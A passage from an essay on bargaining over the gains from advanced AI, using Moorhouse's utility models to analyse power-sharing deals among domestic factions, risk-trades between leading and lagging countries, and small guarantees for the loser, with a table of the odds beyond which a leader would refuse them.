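Even if everyone knew that the United States would win, nobody would know which Americans would control the result. A president whose term ends in January 2029 can't be sure who will hold the office when AI becomes decisive. Suppose the country is certain to get 10,000 units, and four groups inside it are equally likely to take control, leaving the other three with 1 unit each. With logarithmic utility, each group values its gamble at 10 units. The four gambles are therefore worth 40 units in total, and an agreement to share the 10,000 has a surplus of 9,960. That is a larger surplus than Washington and Beijing could have had at even odds.

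Americans could make this agreement without China. China would gain only if the rules also restrained what a winner could do abroad, for instance by requiring several branches of government to approve any use of AI against another country. Domestic limits on power look more likely than a treaty with China because courts and elections can still help enforce them. But the groups have to act before one of them pulls ahead.

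The size of the gains may also remain uncertain. Moorhouse imagines two people, Annie and Bob, who will each own half of a total that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. Annie is indifferent to risk, while Bob's utility is the logarithm of his resources. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she promises him 8 if it is small. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66, and the sure amount Bob would accept in place of his gamble from 31.6 to 35.5.

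The same trade can work between a known leader and a known laggard. Suppose the leader will own nine tenths of the total whatever its size, and the laggard is equally likely to end up with 20 units or 2. If the laggard's utility is logarithmic, it values this prospect the same as a guaranteed amount of about 6.3 units. If it agrees to hand over 10 units when the total is large and receive 4 when it is small, it will have 10 or 6, which it values at about 7.7. The leader gains 3 units on average, so it also benefits if it is indifferent to risk.

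Such a deal may also be easier to enforce than a promise to share victory. The leader has to pay only if AI turns out to be worth less than people hoped, and in that case the leader probably won't be powerful enough to ignore its treaties. But the trade works only if the two sides differ in how much they fear a small total. If both had logarithmic utility and fixed shares, neither would gain. The trade also doesn't protect the laggard against its main fear, a leader that wins everything.

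For individuals, whether there is a reason to agree depends largely on how the new wealth reaches them. If governments auction claims to it, as they do with radio frequencies, people can set aside money for a bet today and settle it later. The first American spectrum auction raised more than $600 million, although people had treated the idea as a joke when it was first seriously proposed. If governments instead give every citizen a share, most of a person's wealth will arrive later, and courts generally won't enforce a promise of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If nobody can sell their share, people might still trade political support.

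Some people may want to trade because they disagree about what matters. Moorhouse describes Ava, who thinks there is a 10% chance that moral inquiry will vindicate a theory on which each unit of resources does 100 times as much good. Ben agrees to give her all 50 of his units if the theory is vindicated, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. Her prospects nearly double by her own measure, and Ben gains slightly. A leading country has less to gain from such a trade with other countries, because one that holds 95% of everything can get only the other 5%.

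Most people also don't know whether they personally will gain or lose from AI. Even if America wins, an American programmer could lose a career while someone who owns the right shares grows rich. The wealthy can't be sure either, since AI may change what houses, shares and skills are worth. This uncertainty gives many voters a selfish reason to support rules that spread the gains, and it will probably last longer than any doubt about which country is ahead. Such rules have few harmful side effects, but legislatures are slow, and voters in the leading country have little reason to extend them to foreigners.

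### Settling for a small guarantee

Even a very unequal deal can protect the laggard from the worst outcome. When the United States has a 95% chance of winning, it would not agree to an even split, but with logarithmic utility it would still guarantee China up to about 37% of the total, and China would accept almost any share. The thresholds below follow from Moorhouse's model.

| Share guaranteed to the laggard | Odds above which the leader refuses (logarithm) | Odds above which the leader refuses (square root) |
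|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 70.4% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 89.3% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 94.8% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 97.4% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

With logarithmic utility, even a guarantee of 1% is worth as much to the laggard as a 50% chance of winning everything. With square-root utility, it is worth as much as a 9% chance, which is still better than the laggard's 5% chance. For a country, such a guarantee might mean secure borders, its own nuclear deterrent and access to AI a generation behind the best.

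The thresholds assume that the laggard accepts its 1% even if it unexpectedly wins, so the leader gives up only 1% and is guaranteed the other 99%. A more natural promise is that whoever wins leaves the loser 1%. The leader gains less from that, and would refuse it if its chance of winning were above about 99.8% with logarithmic utility, or 94.7% with square-root utility. How long such a promise stays possible therefore depends a good deal on how much the leader fears ruin.

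Small guarantees are also easier to enforce. A guarantee of 0.1% would require the winner to give up only 10 units, so each country's starting assets would just about cover the penalty for breaking it. The loser would end up with as much as it had at the start.

This is the most likely way to revive a deal after one side has pulled ahead, because the laggard doesn't have to catch up or threaten anyone. The two governments could agree to it at a single summit. Its main drawback is that a government might present a minimal promise as a fair settlement, and the laggard would have little power to ask for more later. Public pride could also prevent it, as Americans' reactions to unequal splits in Gottfried and Trager's survey suggest. Leaders would therefore do better to present it as a mutual promise of security than as a division of the world.
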